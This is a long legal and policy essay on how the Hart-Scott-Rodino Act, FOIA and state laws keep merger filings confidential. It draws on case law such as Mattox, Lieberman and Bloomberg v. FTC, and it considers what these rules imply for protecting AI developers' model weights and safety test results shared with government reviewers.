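# Confidentiality of Hart-Scott-Rodino merger filings and the protection of AI developers' model information

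## What merging companies and AI developers are asked to give the government

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies planning a large merger to notify the United States federal government, submit business documents and wait before closing. Companies send these premerger filings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), together known as the antitrust agencies. Section 7A(h) bars the agencies from making the filings public, with a few exceptions.

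The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A 2026 federal framework based on Executive Order 14409 covers the examination of some models before release. Government reviewers learn more when developers show them more, but developers have reasons to withhold information. The merger rule is an obvious precedent for a promise of secrecy, because companies have sent the agencies their deal papers under it since 1978. But merging companies must file whether or not they trust the agencies, while a developer under a voluntary agreement can decline.

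### Notifying a merger

Before the Act, companies could close a merger first and argue about its legality later, while consumers bore the harm. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* says that courts often would not unwind a completed deal even when an agency could prove it unlawful. Congress therefore required advance notice.

In 2026, the duty to file begins with deals worth more than $133.9 million. It also depends on the size of the two companies, but only for deals worth up to $535.5 million. *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins, 2026), a Georgetown University course reader, includes these figures, the statute, and much of the agencies' guidance. Reportable deals make up around 15–20% of deal activity in the United States, according to an FTC analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

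The FTC describes the procedure on its website. Buyer and seller usually both file with both agencies, then wait 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale). The agencies decide which of them will investigate further. If that agency wants more information, it issues a "Second Request", and the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited a further period, typically 30 days. The agency can then allow the deal, negotiate conditions or ask a court to block it.

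Few deals receive a Second Request. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, and the FTC and DOJ issued 41 Second Requests, about 2.1% of the cases in which they could have issued one. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a higher preliminary count of 2,555 transactions for fiscal 2026, but notes that such counts tend to shrink when the agencies finalize them.

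The initial filing covers the terms of the deal and the filer's revenues by line of business. Its most revealing part is a set of candid internal documents. Under Item 4(c) of the form, a company must submit every study, survey, analysis or report that its officers or directors wrote or commissioned to assess the deal in terms of market shares, competitors, or potential for growth. Item 4(d) also requires the sales document that bankers prepare for possible buyers, the work of outside advisers, and estimates of the savings the merger would bring. Collins lists remarks in these documents that draw an agency's attention, such as a prediction that prices will rise or a description of the target as the buyer's closest competitor. The FTC adopted a longer form in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026. By April, the agencies were accepting either form, according to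 the Congressional Research Service.

A Second Request is much more extensive. The DOJ's model version of December 2025 covers databases of prices, costs, margins, customers and research projects. It also covers the minutes of all board meetings and any papers the board received, the 20 largest customers for each product with three years of sales to each, and all documents on pricing strategy, research and plans for new products. Companies can negotiate a shorter list, but what remains still gives a nearly complete picture of how the business competes.

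### Weights, training details and test results

An AI developer holds three kinds of information that a reviewer might want, and they differ in what an outsider could do with them.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. A rival could sell access to the model or, less visibly, train its own model on the answers. A hostile state could use the model, and the developer could not monitor that use, cut off access, or prevent further training that removes the model's refusals of dangerous requests. The copy would also help an attacker search for inputs that defeat the safeguards on the developer's public version, because both versions have the same weights.

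Model weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but their usefulness for harm falls more slowly. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights, and a model that can find flaws in software today will be just as able to find them in five years. How much that matters will depend on how much defenders have improved by then.

Training details include the data a developer gathered, how it filtered and mixed them, the methods and settings it chose, and the computing power it used. A rival who read them could avoid repeating the developer's failed experiments. A state building its own models could do the same and estimate how much hardware to buy. Either would still have to pay for the training run. The details lose value as competitors discover the same methods, staff change employers and new techniques replace old ones, though it is hard to predict how quickly this will happen to any particular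 technique. The list of data sources can stay sensitive long after the model has gone out of use, because a copyright owner who finds their work on it may still have grounds to sue.

Test results show what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Ordinary performance scores are useful to a rival mainly before launch, because customers can measure the model themselves afterwards. Results on dangerous abilities can help attackers. A report on how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack would show an attacker how to do the same until the developer fixes the weakness. If someone has stolen the weights, the method will keep working on that copy even after the fix. Test results also record what a developer knew about a risk and when, which may become more useful to a regulator or plaintiff after an accident.

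Most of the information in a merger filing loses its value faster than a model's weights, which still give whoever copied them a working model three years later. Often the most valuable secret in a filing is the deal itself, because a person who hears of a takeover early can trade on the news or organize a competing bid. That advantage ends when the companies announce the merger. Customer prices and product plans stay sensitive for longer, but they describe a business at one moment and are mostly out of date after three years.

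### Routes to harm

The information a company gives the government can harm that company in several ways, and a rule that prevents one kind of harm may not prevent the others.

The most familiar way for a filing to become public is a public records request. A competitor, a journalist or a campaign group asks for the file, and the agency must release whatever it has no lawful ground to withhold. An agency may also release material on its own initiative, perhaps to explain a decision or support a policy, and a ban on publication covers both kinds of release.

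Officials can also pass information to other governments. Several authorities often review the same large merger. For example, those of the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and South Korea all examined the $35 billion merger of the software companies Synopsys and Ansys, which the FTC and DOJ count among the FTC's 2025 cases. Within the United States, state attorneys general may run their own investigations or sue alongside a federal agency. A company can sign a waiver, which is written consent for an agency to share its protected information with a named authority. The company has to assess the secrecy laws and computer systems of each new recipient.

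Information given to an agency can also become public through the courts or Congress. If the agency sues, the evidence it uses can become public at trial. Congressional committees can ask for documents as part of their oversight of the agencies, and their members have their own political reasons to publicize what they find.

The agency's own use of the material can also hurt a company, even if no outsider sees it. Robinson reports that Cintas and UniFirst, two suppliers of work uniforms, certified that they had substantially complied with their Second Requests, and that the FTC and a group of states sued to stop their merger two months later, on December 2, 2026. In an older case that Collins recounts, Automatic Data Processing bought AutoInfo in 1995 after submitting a filing with no Item 4(c) papers. After customers complained about price increases, the FTC investigated and found a marketing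 plan on how the purchase would let the company "monopolize" information services for car salvage yards. Automatic Data Processing paid a $2.97 million penalty for the defective filing and, in a separate settlement, agreed to sell the business it had bought.

Confidentiality does not stop the government from using a company's information in an enforcement action against it. A company worried about enforcement would need a use restriction, which limits what the government may do with information it holds rather than whom it may tell. A general use restriction would make little sense in merger review, because the agencies collect the filings to decide whether to sue. The question is more open for AI. A developer might willingly show a failed safety test to a technical reviewer but still fear that the report will reach a consumer protection lawyer in another department.

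The last danger is theft, by an intruder in the agency's network or by a dishonest employee. Legal penalties may deter the employee but are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. Companies have had to accept the risk of theft for merger papers, but for model weights it is probably the main danger, since a single copy gives the thief the whole model.

### The Freedom of Information Act

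The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) became law in 1966. According to the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, it gives any person a right, enforceable in court, to obtain federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions protects them. When only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

The Freedom of Information Act covers executive departments and independent regulators, including the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, and the FTC. It does not cover Congress or the courts. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview from the Congressional Research Service (Barczewski, 2024), cites court rulings that the Act does not cover the National Security Council either. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that an agency does not "withhold" a record that left its possession before the request arrived,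 but it did not decide whether this applies when officials move a document out on purpose to defeat a request.

Four of the nine exemptions bear on merger filings and AI models:

- Exemption 1 covers national defense and foreign policy information that the government has properly classified.
- Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person.
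- Exemption 5 covers memoranda within and between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, such as drafts and advice leading up to a decision.

Merger filings fall under FOIA's Exemption 3. The DOJ's list of *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes section 7A(h), based on a January 2024 district court ruling. It also includes laws on tax returns, patent applications and census data. Congress can pass more such laws, but any statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must cite Exemption 3 expressly. A new secrecy law for AI models would not qualify without that citation.

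FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Since 2016, an agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Any prohibition on disclosure must therefore come from another law, such as Section 7A(h) or the Trade Secrets Act. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and it covers much of the same information as Exemption 4.

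A 1987 executive order generally requires an agency that thinks it may have to release confidential commercial information to notify the company that supplied it and consider the company's objections. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can file a reverse-FOIA suit asking a court to block the release. The company bears the burden of proof, and the court gives the agency's decision a fair amount of deference.

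When a requester sues for records that an agency has refused to release, the burden shifts to the agency to justify withholding them. The judge considers the question afresh, although judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Because the requester cannot easily argue about documents they haven't seen, agencies commonly file a *Vaughn* index, named after a 1973 appeals court decision. The index lists what the agency has withheld, which exemption it relies on for each part, and why that exemption applies. A judge who finds the explanation inadequate can read the documents in private, but this is uncommon. The index can itself reveal sensitive information, since it usually shows that a record exists and roughly what it concerns. An entry for a report on the cyber abilities of an unreleased model would interest the developer's competitors even if the agency never released any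 of the report.

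## The ban on releasing merger filings: text, history and reach

Section 7A(h) covers everything a company files, sensitive or not. This spares the antitrust agencies much of the work of defending each page they withhold, because they do not have to decide whether a competitor could profit from it. ProPublica's *15 USC 18a(h)* reproduces the two-sentence provision in a collection of the secrecy laws that agencies cite when they refuse FOIA requests.

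### The four clauses

The provision applies to "any information or documentary material" that a company files with the FTC or the head of the Antitrust Division under the HSR Act. It begins by exempting this material from disclosure under FOIA, so a competitor or journalist cannot force an agency to hand over a filing. FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold material but do not require it to, so if the provision stopped there, the agency could still publish the filing. An FTC chair who wanted to show voters how two companies planned to treat their customers could then post the documents on the FTC's website, subject only to more general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act.

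The next clause removes that choice: "no such information or documentary material may be made public." It binds the agency even if nobody has requested anything, has no time limit, and gives officials no power to decide that the public interest outweighs the company's. It protects material regardless of how sensitive it is, so a list of a company's offices gets the same protection as its pricing plans.

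The ban has an exception for material that "may be relevant to any administrative or judicial action or proceeding". An agency that sues to block a merger can use the companies' own documents as evidence. The text requires only relevance, so the agency does not need a judge's permission, and the proceeding does not have to concern the merger for which the company filed.

The second sentence preserves disclosure to either house of Congress and to any authorized committee or subcommittee.

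The next part of the statute, section 7A(i), preserves the agencies' power to challenge a merger they have already let through and to demand more documents from the companies under other laws at any time.

### The 1976 compromise

In early 1976 the House of Representatives passed three antitrust bills, one of them on premerger notice. The Senate passed its own version on June 10, but the House refused it. Members of the two chambers settled their differences informally over the summer, and the result became law on September 30. Judge Higginbotham reconstructed this history in *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), in which his appeals court refused to let the Texas attorney general see papers that Chevron and Gulf had filed.

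Secrecy was one of the points in dispute. The Senate's bill would have left the filings subject to FOIA. Higginbotham wrote that anyone could then have obtained them on demand. This slightly exaggerates, because Exemption 4 would still have protected some of the contents, but officials would have had to review each filing and justify what they withheld.

Senator Roman Hruska had tried to prevent this on May 27. He proposed an amendment with the same wording as the eventual section 7A(h) and told the Senate it would ensure companies "are not prejudiced by submitting confidential information" about a merger. The House bill also protected the filings, and the compromise followed that bill.

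Representative Peter Rodino told the House that the FOIA exemption meant the government "cannot be forced to disclose" premerger data "to the public". The separate ban, he said, meant the agencies "cannot discretionarily release premerger data to anyone" outside judicial or administrative proceedings. Both safeguards came from the rules on civil investigative demands, which are orders the DOJ uses to obtain documents in civil antitrust investigations. Rodino wanted premerger filings to have the same protection because they would contain much the same information.

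Congress's reasons for preferring the House's approach are less clear. Higginbotham found no record of the bargaining. He suggested that Congress may have feared companies would file slowly or incompletely if they thought their papers would become public, and that it may have wanted to keep the regulation of very large mergers in federal hands. The first suggestion is also the main argument for promising secrecy to AI developers. But it was a judge's guess about motives, and the HSR Act has never operated without section 7A(h), so there is no earlier period to compare.

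The exception for Congress may have been a response to a particular lawsuit. While legislators were debating the Act, Ashland Oil was in court disputing whether the FTC could give trade secrets to Congress under an older law. Higginbotham thought legislators may have spelled out the exception so that nobody could bring the same challenge over merger filings.

### What the ban covers

The agencies read section 7A(h) broadly. The US government described their reading in a note for the OECD's *Discussion on How to Define Confidential Information* (2013), a meeting of competition authorities. The agencies apply the ban to the notification form, to everything companies produce in answer to a Second Request, and to information the merging companies volunteer. They also refuse to reveal whether companies have filed at all, whether they have issued a Second Request, and when the waiting period ends.

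An agency that confirmed the date of a merger filing on its calendar would also confirm the filing, and might reveal a deal the companies had not yet announced, even though the date itself is not obviously something that a company "filed".

On the same reading, even other federal departments may not see a filing unless the company signs a waiver. This can be awkward for the Department of War, which wants to know how mergers will affect its suppliers. A law passed in 2023 may require some companies to send the department a copy of their filing directly. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the antitrust agencies asked how requesting voluntary waivers for the department would affect companies. In *Comment for the Record*, Hedger (2026) replied for NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, that such waivers should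 remain voluntary.

The statute requires publicity in one situation, when the agencies end a waiting period early. They must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that they do not intend to act against the deal during that period. The FTC also announces the early ending on its website. A company that wants to close sooner therefore has to accept that the public will learn of its filing.

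Early termination notices used to reveal a large share of reportable deals. Two FTC commissioners wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) that half of reportable transactions received early termination before the agencies suspended the practice in February 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC's commissioners agreed to consider requests for early termination again once the longer filing form took effect in 2025. The notices reveal that a deal exists and has passed its first review, but the companies' documents stay secret.

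### Bloomberg's request for the warning letters

A lawsuit over FTC letters showed a limit of the ban. In August 2021 the FTC announced that so many companies were filing that it could not investigate every deal within the statutory deadline. It began sending some of them form letters warning that its investigation was still open and that they would close their deals at their own risk. Phillips and Wilson objected that the FTC was ignoring the Act's timetable, and pointed out that the DOJ was coping with the same surge. The letters were therefore of some public interest, but the FTC did not publish the recipients' names.

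A Bloomberg reporter, Nylen (2022), requested all the letters on June 23, 2022. The FTC refused five days later under Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings. Bloomberg appealed within the agency. Its lawyer argued that a form letter that contained no conclusion about a deal's legality could hardly be part of an expected enforcement case, and that the FTC had not explained what harm releasing the letters would cause.

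In August the FTC rejected the appeal and said its staff should also have cited Exemption 3 together with section 7A(h). The letters contained names, addresses and deal details that the FTC had taken from the companies' filings. The FTC said it could not disclose such records before, during or after the merger, and that it also had to withhold anything that would reveal that a company had filed.

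Bloomberg sued the FTC in October 2022. Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled partly for each side in January 2024, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *Bloomberg LP v. FTC* (2024). The DOJ includes section 7A(h) on its list of Exemption 3 statutes because of this ruling. The judge accepted that the FTC could withhold most of the contents. According to Blutstein's *Court opinion issued Jan. 16, 2024* (2024), the agency could not withhold the names of filers that were already public, the dates of the letters, or the standard wording. Exemption 7(A) did not protect these either.

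The FTC therefore had to release its letters to companies that had themselves reported that their deal was under review, but only the dates of the other letters (Bloomberg, *FTC Must Release Some ‘Close At Risk’ Deal Letters, Judge Rules*, 2024). By April 2024 Bloomberg had obtained records of at least 204 letters. The recipients included Pfizer, Baxter and Thermo Fisher (Bloomberg Law, *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher, 200 Companies Warned by FTC Over Deals*, 2024).

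Section 7A(h) gives less protection to what an agency writes than to what a company files. The agency has to separate the company's information from its own words, and a company that talks about its filing gives up confidentiality for the fact that it filed. A government report on an AI model would raise similar problems even under an equally strict statute, because the report would mix the developer's information with the reviewer's own findings.

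### Notice before disclosure, and penalties for a leak

Section 7A(h) does not require an agency to warn a company before using its documents in a case. When the FTC issued its first premerger rules in 1978, it promised "reasonable notice, when possible", but only to companies that were not parties to the proceeding. The FTC's *Confidentiality of HSR Information* (1980), also known as Formal Interpretation No. 10, extended the promise to everyone. Since then, both agencies' policy has been to give a company 10 days' notice "whenever possible" before putting its filing on the public record.

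Sometimes the agency has to move faster, for example when it needs an emergency order to stop a merger from closing. Its staff must then give as much notice as they reasonably can and tell the court where the material came from. They must also ask the judge to review it privately until the company has had time to seek a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence. This procedure helps companies, but it is an instruction to staff that leaves plenty of room for exceptions. It applies only to legal proceedings, so it does not protect papers sent to Congress.

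Section 7A(h) sets no penalty for officials who break it and gives the injured company no express right to damages. Another part of the Act sets a civil penalty, originally $10,000 a day, for any person who violates "any provision of this section". Read literally, this could include the secrecy clause, but the penalty is owed to the United States, which has to sue to collect it. Such a penalty suits companies that fail to file but makes very little sense against the government's own agency. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed penalty of $250 million over alleged filing violations, with a court deadline on December 22, 2026.

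An official who leaked a filing could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act, but only if the leak included business secrets, whereas section 7A(h) covers the entire filing. A company worried about leaks has to rely largely on the agencies' discipline.

### Documents that reach the agencies by other routes

Section 7A(h) protects a document, such as a pricing study, because of how an agency obtained it. If the FTC gets the same document another way, weaker rules apply.

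Unlike the ban on releasing merger filings, section 6(f) of the FTC Act gives the FTC a general power to publish what it learns when that serves the public interest, but excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Higginbotham traced this power to 1914, when the House wanted the new commission to inform the public about the conduct of big business. Since 1980 the FTC has also been able to give confidential material to federal and state law enforcement agencies that first certify they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement.

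Documents that the FTC compels a company to produce in an investigation have stronger protection. The government's note for the OECD explains that the FTC may not publish them without the company's consent, except in limited cases such as court proceedings. But it may share them with other law enforcement agencies that give the same assurances of confidentiality. If a company submits information other than in an investigation and marks it confidential, the FTC can release it after 10 days' notice if it decides that section 6(f) does not cover it.

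The confidentiality rules for the DOJ's civil investigative demands come closest to the merger rule, as Rodino intended. The DOJ generally needs the company's consent to disclose what it obtains, but it may use the material in depositions, before courts and grand juries, and in other federal agencies' proceedings, including FTC investigations.

The FTC Act gives companies one protection that section 7A(h) does not, because it requires the FTC to tell a company when Congress asks for its confidential information.

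Several of these rules usually apply in a single merger investigation. The HSR Act allows the agencies to demand further documents only from the merging companies and their staff, so customers and competitors provide documents under other laws or voluntarily. The Act would also be of limited value to an AI developer, because section 7A(h) would cover safety test results submitted as part of a merger review but not the same results sent to CAISI.

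### How much companies have to file

How much confidential material the agencies hold depends partly on what the filing form requires. The version that took effect in February 2025 required much more than the older deal documents. Companies had to describe products they were developing but not yet selling, their supply relationships, the people and funds able to influence the merged company, and some earlier acquisitions. They also had to submit documents from the person in charge of assessing the deal, even if that person was neither an officer nor a director. The descriptions of unreleased products are probably the part of an initial merger filing closest to an AI developer's information about an unreleased model.

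The FTC expected the average filing to take about 105 hours instead of 37, according to Hedger. The Congressional Research Service gives 68 hours, which is the difference between those two figures.

The lawsuit that ended the longer form was mainly about this burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argued that the FTC had never identified a deal it missed because of gaps in the old form. The Texas court agreed that the benefits were unproven, and weighed them against an estimated $139.3 million a year in extra costs. Neither of its grounds for striking down the form concerned secrecy. The Act allows the FTC to require only what is "necessary and appropriate", so the business groups had a good reason to argue about cost whatever they thought about secrecy. Perhaps companies also trust section 7A(h) enough not to worry much about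 leaks.

By then the agencies had received more than 3,000 filings under the longer form. The agencies apply section 7A(h) to volunteered information, so companies that still choose that form should get the same protection for their extra answers. In May 2026 the appeals court paused the case until the end of the year, and the agencies aimed to publish any new proposal by then, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026).

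In their March 2026 request for comment, the agencies suggest that a new form could require more information about foreign state investors and sales to the US government. They also raise "reverse acquihires", in which a company hires another firm's key employees and licenses its technology without formally buying the firm. The agencies believe that companies are structuring some deals to avoid the reporting rules. If the agencies extended the rules to these deals, they would receive confidential documents about transactions that they may now learn of only from the news.

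### What the agencies publish

The agencies publish a lot about how the system works but very little about individual filings. The rules, the form, each year's thresholds and the formal interpretations are all public. The FTC has posted the number of reported transactions each month since December 2020. Robinson reports a preliminary figure of 260 for November 2026, up from 202 in October. The agencies also publish an annual report, although their legal duty to send one to Congress lapsed in 2000.

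Phillips and Wilson asked for more detail on how many of the reported transactions were really mergers, how many involved companies in the same industry, and how many were purchases of minority stakes. With around 2,000 transactions a year, the FTC could publish most of these figures without identifying the companies involved. A body that reviews AI models would have to be more careful because there are few leading developers. If it announced that it had examined one model in June, competitors might easily guess whose it was.

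### An invented filing, from submission to closing

Suppose Alder, which makes scheduling software for hospitals, agrees to buy its smaller rival Birch for $900 million. The companies have not announced the deal. On March 2, each company files with both agencies. Alder's filing includes a memo to its board in which the chief executive predicts that the purchase will allow an 8% price increase.

For now, only the companies, their advisers and the agencies' staff know about the filing. The FTC will not confirm to reporters that it exists, and a FOIA request for it will fail. State attorneys general, foreign competition authorities and other federal departments cannot see it without a waiver. Section 7A(h) would not stop the FTC from giving the filing to a congressional committee.

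On March 12 Alder announces the deal and tells investors that it has filed for antitrust review. After the Bloomberg ruling, the FTC would struggle to justify redacting Alder's name from a released letter on the ground that the filing is secret, but the board memo is still fully protected.

The FTC issues a Second Request on March 30. It does not announce the request, though Alder may. Over the next four months, the companies hand over price databases and board minutes, which have the same protection as the original filing. If the deal had looked harmless, Alder could have asked for early termination, and the agencies would have published a notice when they granted it.

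Meanwhile, FTC staff interview several hospitals and compel a third software company to produce documents. The hospitals and the company will guess that there is an investigation, but the staff cannot show them the memo. The FTC may give the third company's documents, but not Alder's, to a state attorney general who promises confidentiality.

Both companies have complied by August 3, so the second waiting period ends on September 2. If the FTC sues before then, it will want to quote the memo. It should give Alder 10 days' notice if it can, under its policy, and Alder can ask the judge to keep the memo sealed. The memo may not stay sealed for long, because its prediction of higher prices would be central to the case.

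Suppose the FTC decides not to sue, and the companies close the deal on September 4. The filing appears in the FTC's own publications only as one more transaction in the count for March. A year later, Alder raises its prices by 8%, and a hospital asks the FTC for the file. The FTC must refuse, although it could still use the memo in its own case against the completed merger.

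## State attorneys general, courts and Congress: who else may read the filings

Section 7A(h) forbids the antitrust agencies from making a filing public, but it does not define "public". The gap matters most to state attorneys general, who can sue under federal antitrust law or their own states' laws to stop a merger that would harm their residents. In 1984 several of them asked the FTC for the papers on two large oil mergers and promised to keep them secret. They argued that an official who had made that promise was not a member of the public.

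### Two oil mergers

Texaco agreed in January 1984 to buy Getty Oil for about $10.1 billion. Over the next few months, the attorneys general of Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island asked the FTC for the companies' filings and for its staff's memoranda on the deal. Chevron and Gulf notified the agencies of their merger in March, and Texas asked for the papers on that deal on April 1. According to Higginbotham, the Texas attorney general was worried about gasoline sales in some West Texas towns. He also hoped for help from the FTC's petroleum section, which had assigned more than 70 professionals to the merger.

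The states had some reason to expect the FTC to agree. Its general counsel had given merger filings to state officials in confidence before, and Commissioner Pertschuk said the agency had done so since at least 1979, but the DOJ had always refused. On May 2, 1984, the FTC's commissioners formally considered the question for the first time and decided, by three votes to two, that section 7A(h) gave them no power to share the filings. The FTC then turned Texas down as well, and the states sued in two courts.

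Texas lost, but the other states won at first in *Lieberman v. FTC* (1984), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. Judge Blumenfeld held that giving papers to an official who promises secrecy does not make them public. He relied on *Interco*, a 1979 case about section 6(f) of the FTC Act, which then barred the FTC from making trade secrets and customers' names public. The *Interco* court let the agency share such information in confidence with 22 attorneys general. The FTC had argued for that result, so in 1984 it was asking a judge to reject its own earlier reading of very similar words. Congress wrote the *Interco* rule into section 6(f) in 1980, and Blumenfeld thought the same policy should apply to merger filings.

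Both appeals courts ruled for the FTC in 1985. In the Texas case, *Mattox*, Judge Higginbotham reasoned that Congress had listed the disclosures it would allow and meant to forbid all others. Texas wanted the papers for a possible challenge to a merger that the FTC had already provisionally approved. Higginbotham thought this was a good example of why Congress might have wanted to leave the largest mergers to federal officials.

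Judge Oakes was less certain when he reversed Blumenfeld in the Second Circuit's *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985). He found that neither the wording nor the legislative history settled the question. He relied mainly on how the Act works, since it gives federal officials a short time to study a merger and provides only for federal action. He doubted that Congress wanted the staffs of fifty attorneys general "sitting as oversight committees" over the FTC and DOJ and possibly causing delays.

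The Second Circuit's ruling also covered the staff memoranda. The states had limited the case to documents the FTC had written, to speed it up. The FTC said it could not separate the companies' information from its staff's analysis, and Oakes treated the memoranda like the filings. He did not examine whether the staff could have removed the companies' information and handed over the rest. The judge in the Bloomberg case made the FTC do this with its warning letters, but Bloomberg had a right to the rest under FOIA, while the state officials were asking the FTC to use its discretion.

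The same issue would come up if a government reviewer wrote a report on an AI model. Under *Lieberman*, a rule keeping the developer's submissions secret could also keep the reviewer's conclusions from state officials, even though those conclusions may be the information a state most needs.

### Weighing the courts' reasons

Both appeals courts relied on the sentence in section 7A(h) that preserves disclosure to Congress. Oakes reasoned that if "public" excludes state officials, it must also exclude members of Congress, which would make that sentence unnecessary.

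This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes add a sentence just to remove doubt, and the Ashland Oil lawsuit gave them a reason to do so in 1976. The drafters may also have copied the sentence from the law on the DOJ's civil investigative demands, which contains a nearly identical one. The sentence is necessary there because that law lets only authorized DOJ personnel examine the documents without the supplier's consent. Section 7A(h) has the sentence about Congress but not the strict rule, and uses only the looser words "made public".

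The difference in wording supports the states, but Representative Rodino's speech to the House supports the FTC, because he said both sets of documents would have the same protection. In a later letter, which the states gave to the Second Circuit, Rodino said that as far as he remembered, Congress had not considered the question. Oakes gave the letter little or no weight because a legislator cannot change a law's legislative history after the vote.

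The comparison with section 6(f) is also weaker than either side suggested. Higginbotham pointed out that Congress enacted the two provisions 62 years apart and for opposite purposes. But *Interco* concerned section 6(f)'s exception for trade secrets, which protected companies much as section 7A(h) does. On the other hand, Congress could not have had *Interco* in mind when it enacted section 7A(h) in 1976, because the case was decided three years later. In 1980 Congress expressly allowed the FTC to share information with the states, but only information obtained under the FTC Act, and said that it was not overriding other bans on disclosure. It could easily have added the states to section 7A(h) at the same time. The fact that it didn't is the best evidence for the FTC's reading, although a later Congress's inaction is only a weak guide to what an earlier one meant.

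The argument about central control has not held up well. The Supreme Court held in 1990, in California's case against the supermarket company American Stores, that a state can ask a court to break up a completed merger even after the FTC has approved it. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026) describes states acting independently against Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve states later settled the Paramount case, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown announces settlement with Paramount/Warner*. Withholding the filings has not stopped states from enforcing merger law, and mostly means that they have to ask the companies for the same papers again.

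The two appeals courts also differed over deference. In 1984, in Chevron v. NRDC, the Supreme Court had told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Higginbotham used this rule as a fallback, reasoning that even on the view most favorable to Texas, the statute was only ambiguous, so the agencies' reading would win. Oakes declined to defer because Congress had put two agencies in charge of the Act and they might disagree in another case. Blumenfeld had also declined, because the FTC had changed its position.

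The Supreme Court ended this form of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That does not affect the reasoning in *Lieberman*, because Oakes did not rely on deference. Higginbotham used it in *Mattox* as a fallback, which is no longer available, but he had already read the text in the FTC's favor, and the Supreme Court said that its new approach did not by itself undo earlier decisions. A state could still try the argument in another circuit, where neither ruling is binding, but it would have to overcome two appeals court opinions and four decades of agency practice.

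### Waivers and the new state laws

In practice, states have relied on the companies' consent. When state officials join a federal investigation, they ask the merging companies for waivers that let the FTC or DOJ share the filings, according to the National Law Review. Under the usual terms, set out in a 1998 protocol between the federal agencies and the state attorneys general, the companies agree to give the states what they give the federal agency and to waive confidentiality so that federal and state staff can discuss it. The states agree to keep the material confidential.

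A company can refuse to grant a waiver, but a state can then use its own investigative powers to demand documents. Most companies would rather answer one set of questions than several. A waiver also lets federal and state staff compare their views before either goes to court, which may help the companies if the federal staff see little wrong with the deal.

Some states no longer need consent to see the initial filing. In 2024 the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts model laws for states, wrote an act that requires companies to send a copy to the state attorney general. Because the companies send it themselves, the FTC and DOJ disclose nothing, and *Mattox* and *Lieberman* do not apply.

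Washington was the first state to adopt the uniform act. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Antitrust Premerger Notification Act* (2025), a company with its main office in the state must send the attorney general the federal form and its accompanying documents. A company based elsewhere must send the form if its yearly sales in Washington of the products involved are at least 20% of the federal filing threshold, or $26.78 million in 2026. It must supply the documents within seven days if the attorney general asks. Washington also requires the form from health care providers that do business there. A company that does not comply risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

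If Alder, the invented hospital software company, had its main office in Seattle, Washington's attorney general would receive the board memo on the predicted 8% price increase on the same day as the FTC. The attorney general would still need a waiver or a separate demand to get the price databases that Alder later produced in answer to the Second Request, because the act covers only what a company files with the form.

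Washington's secrecy clause avoids the ambiguity that led to the 1984 lawsuits. The attorney general may not "make public or disclose" the papers, the fact that a company filed them, or the proposed merger. The state's public records law does not apply to the papers. The attorney general may use them in a legal proceeding only if the merger is relevant to the proceeding and a protective order covers the papers. Section 7A(h) sets neither condition. The Washington act also has no exception for the state legislature. Anyone drafting a secrecy rule for AI developers' information could copy the word "disclose", because a ban only on making information public leaves room to argue that it may be shared with other officials.

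Sharing between states is the weak point. Washington State may pass a filing to any state whose law is at least as protective. It must give the company two business days' notice, but the company cannot block the transfer. Washington may also give information to the FTC and DOJ, although those agencies cannot send it the companies' filings in return without a waiver. As more states adopt the model act, more offices will hold copies of the same board papers, giving an intruder more places to steal them from.

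Colorado adopted the act in 2025 and tightened it a year later. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1427* (2026) requires the attorney general to provide a secure way to receive and store filings. Before Colorado shares a filing with another state, that state must assure Colorado that it will keep the filing confidential, and the company must get five business days' notice. The attorney general must return or destroy the papers within 120 days after the deal closes or any directly related court case ends, whichever is later, unless a court order or another law provides otherwise. The changes took effect on August 12, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Update* (2026).

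Section 7A(h) sets no deadline for destroying material. A deadline like Colorado's would matter more for a copy of a model's weights than for merger papers.

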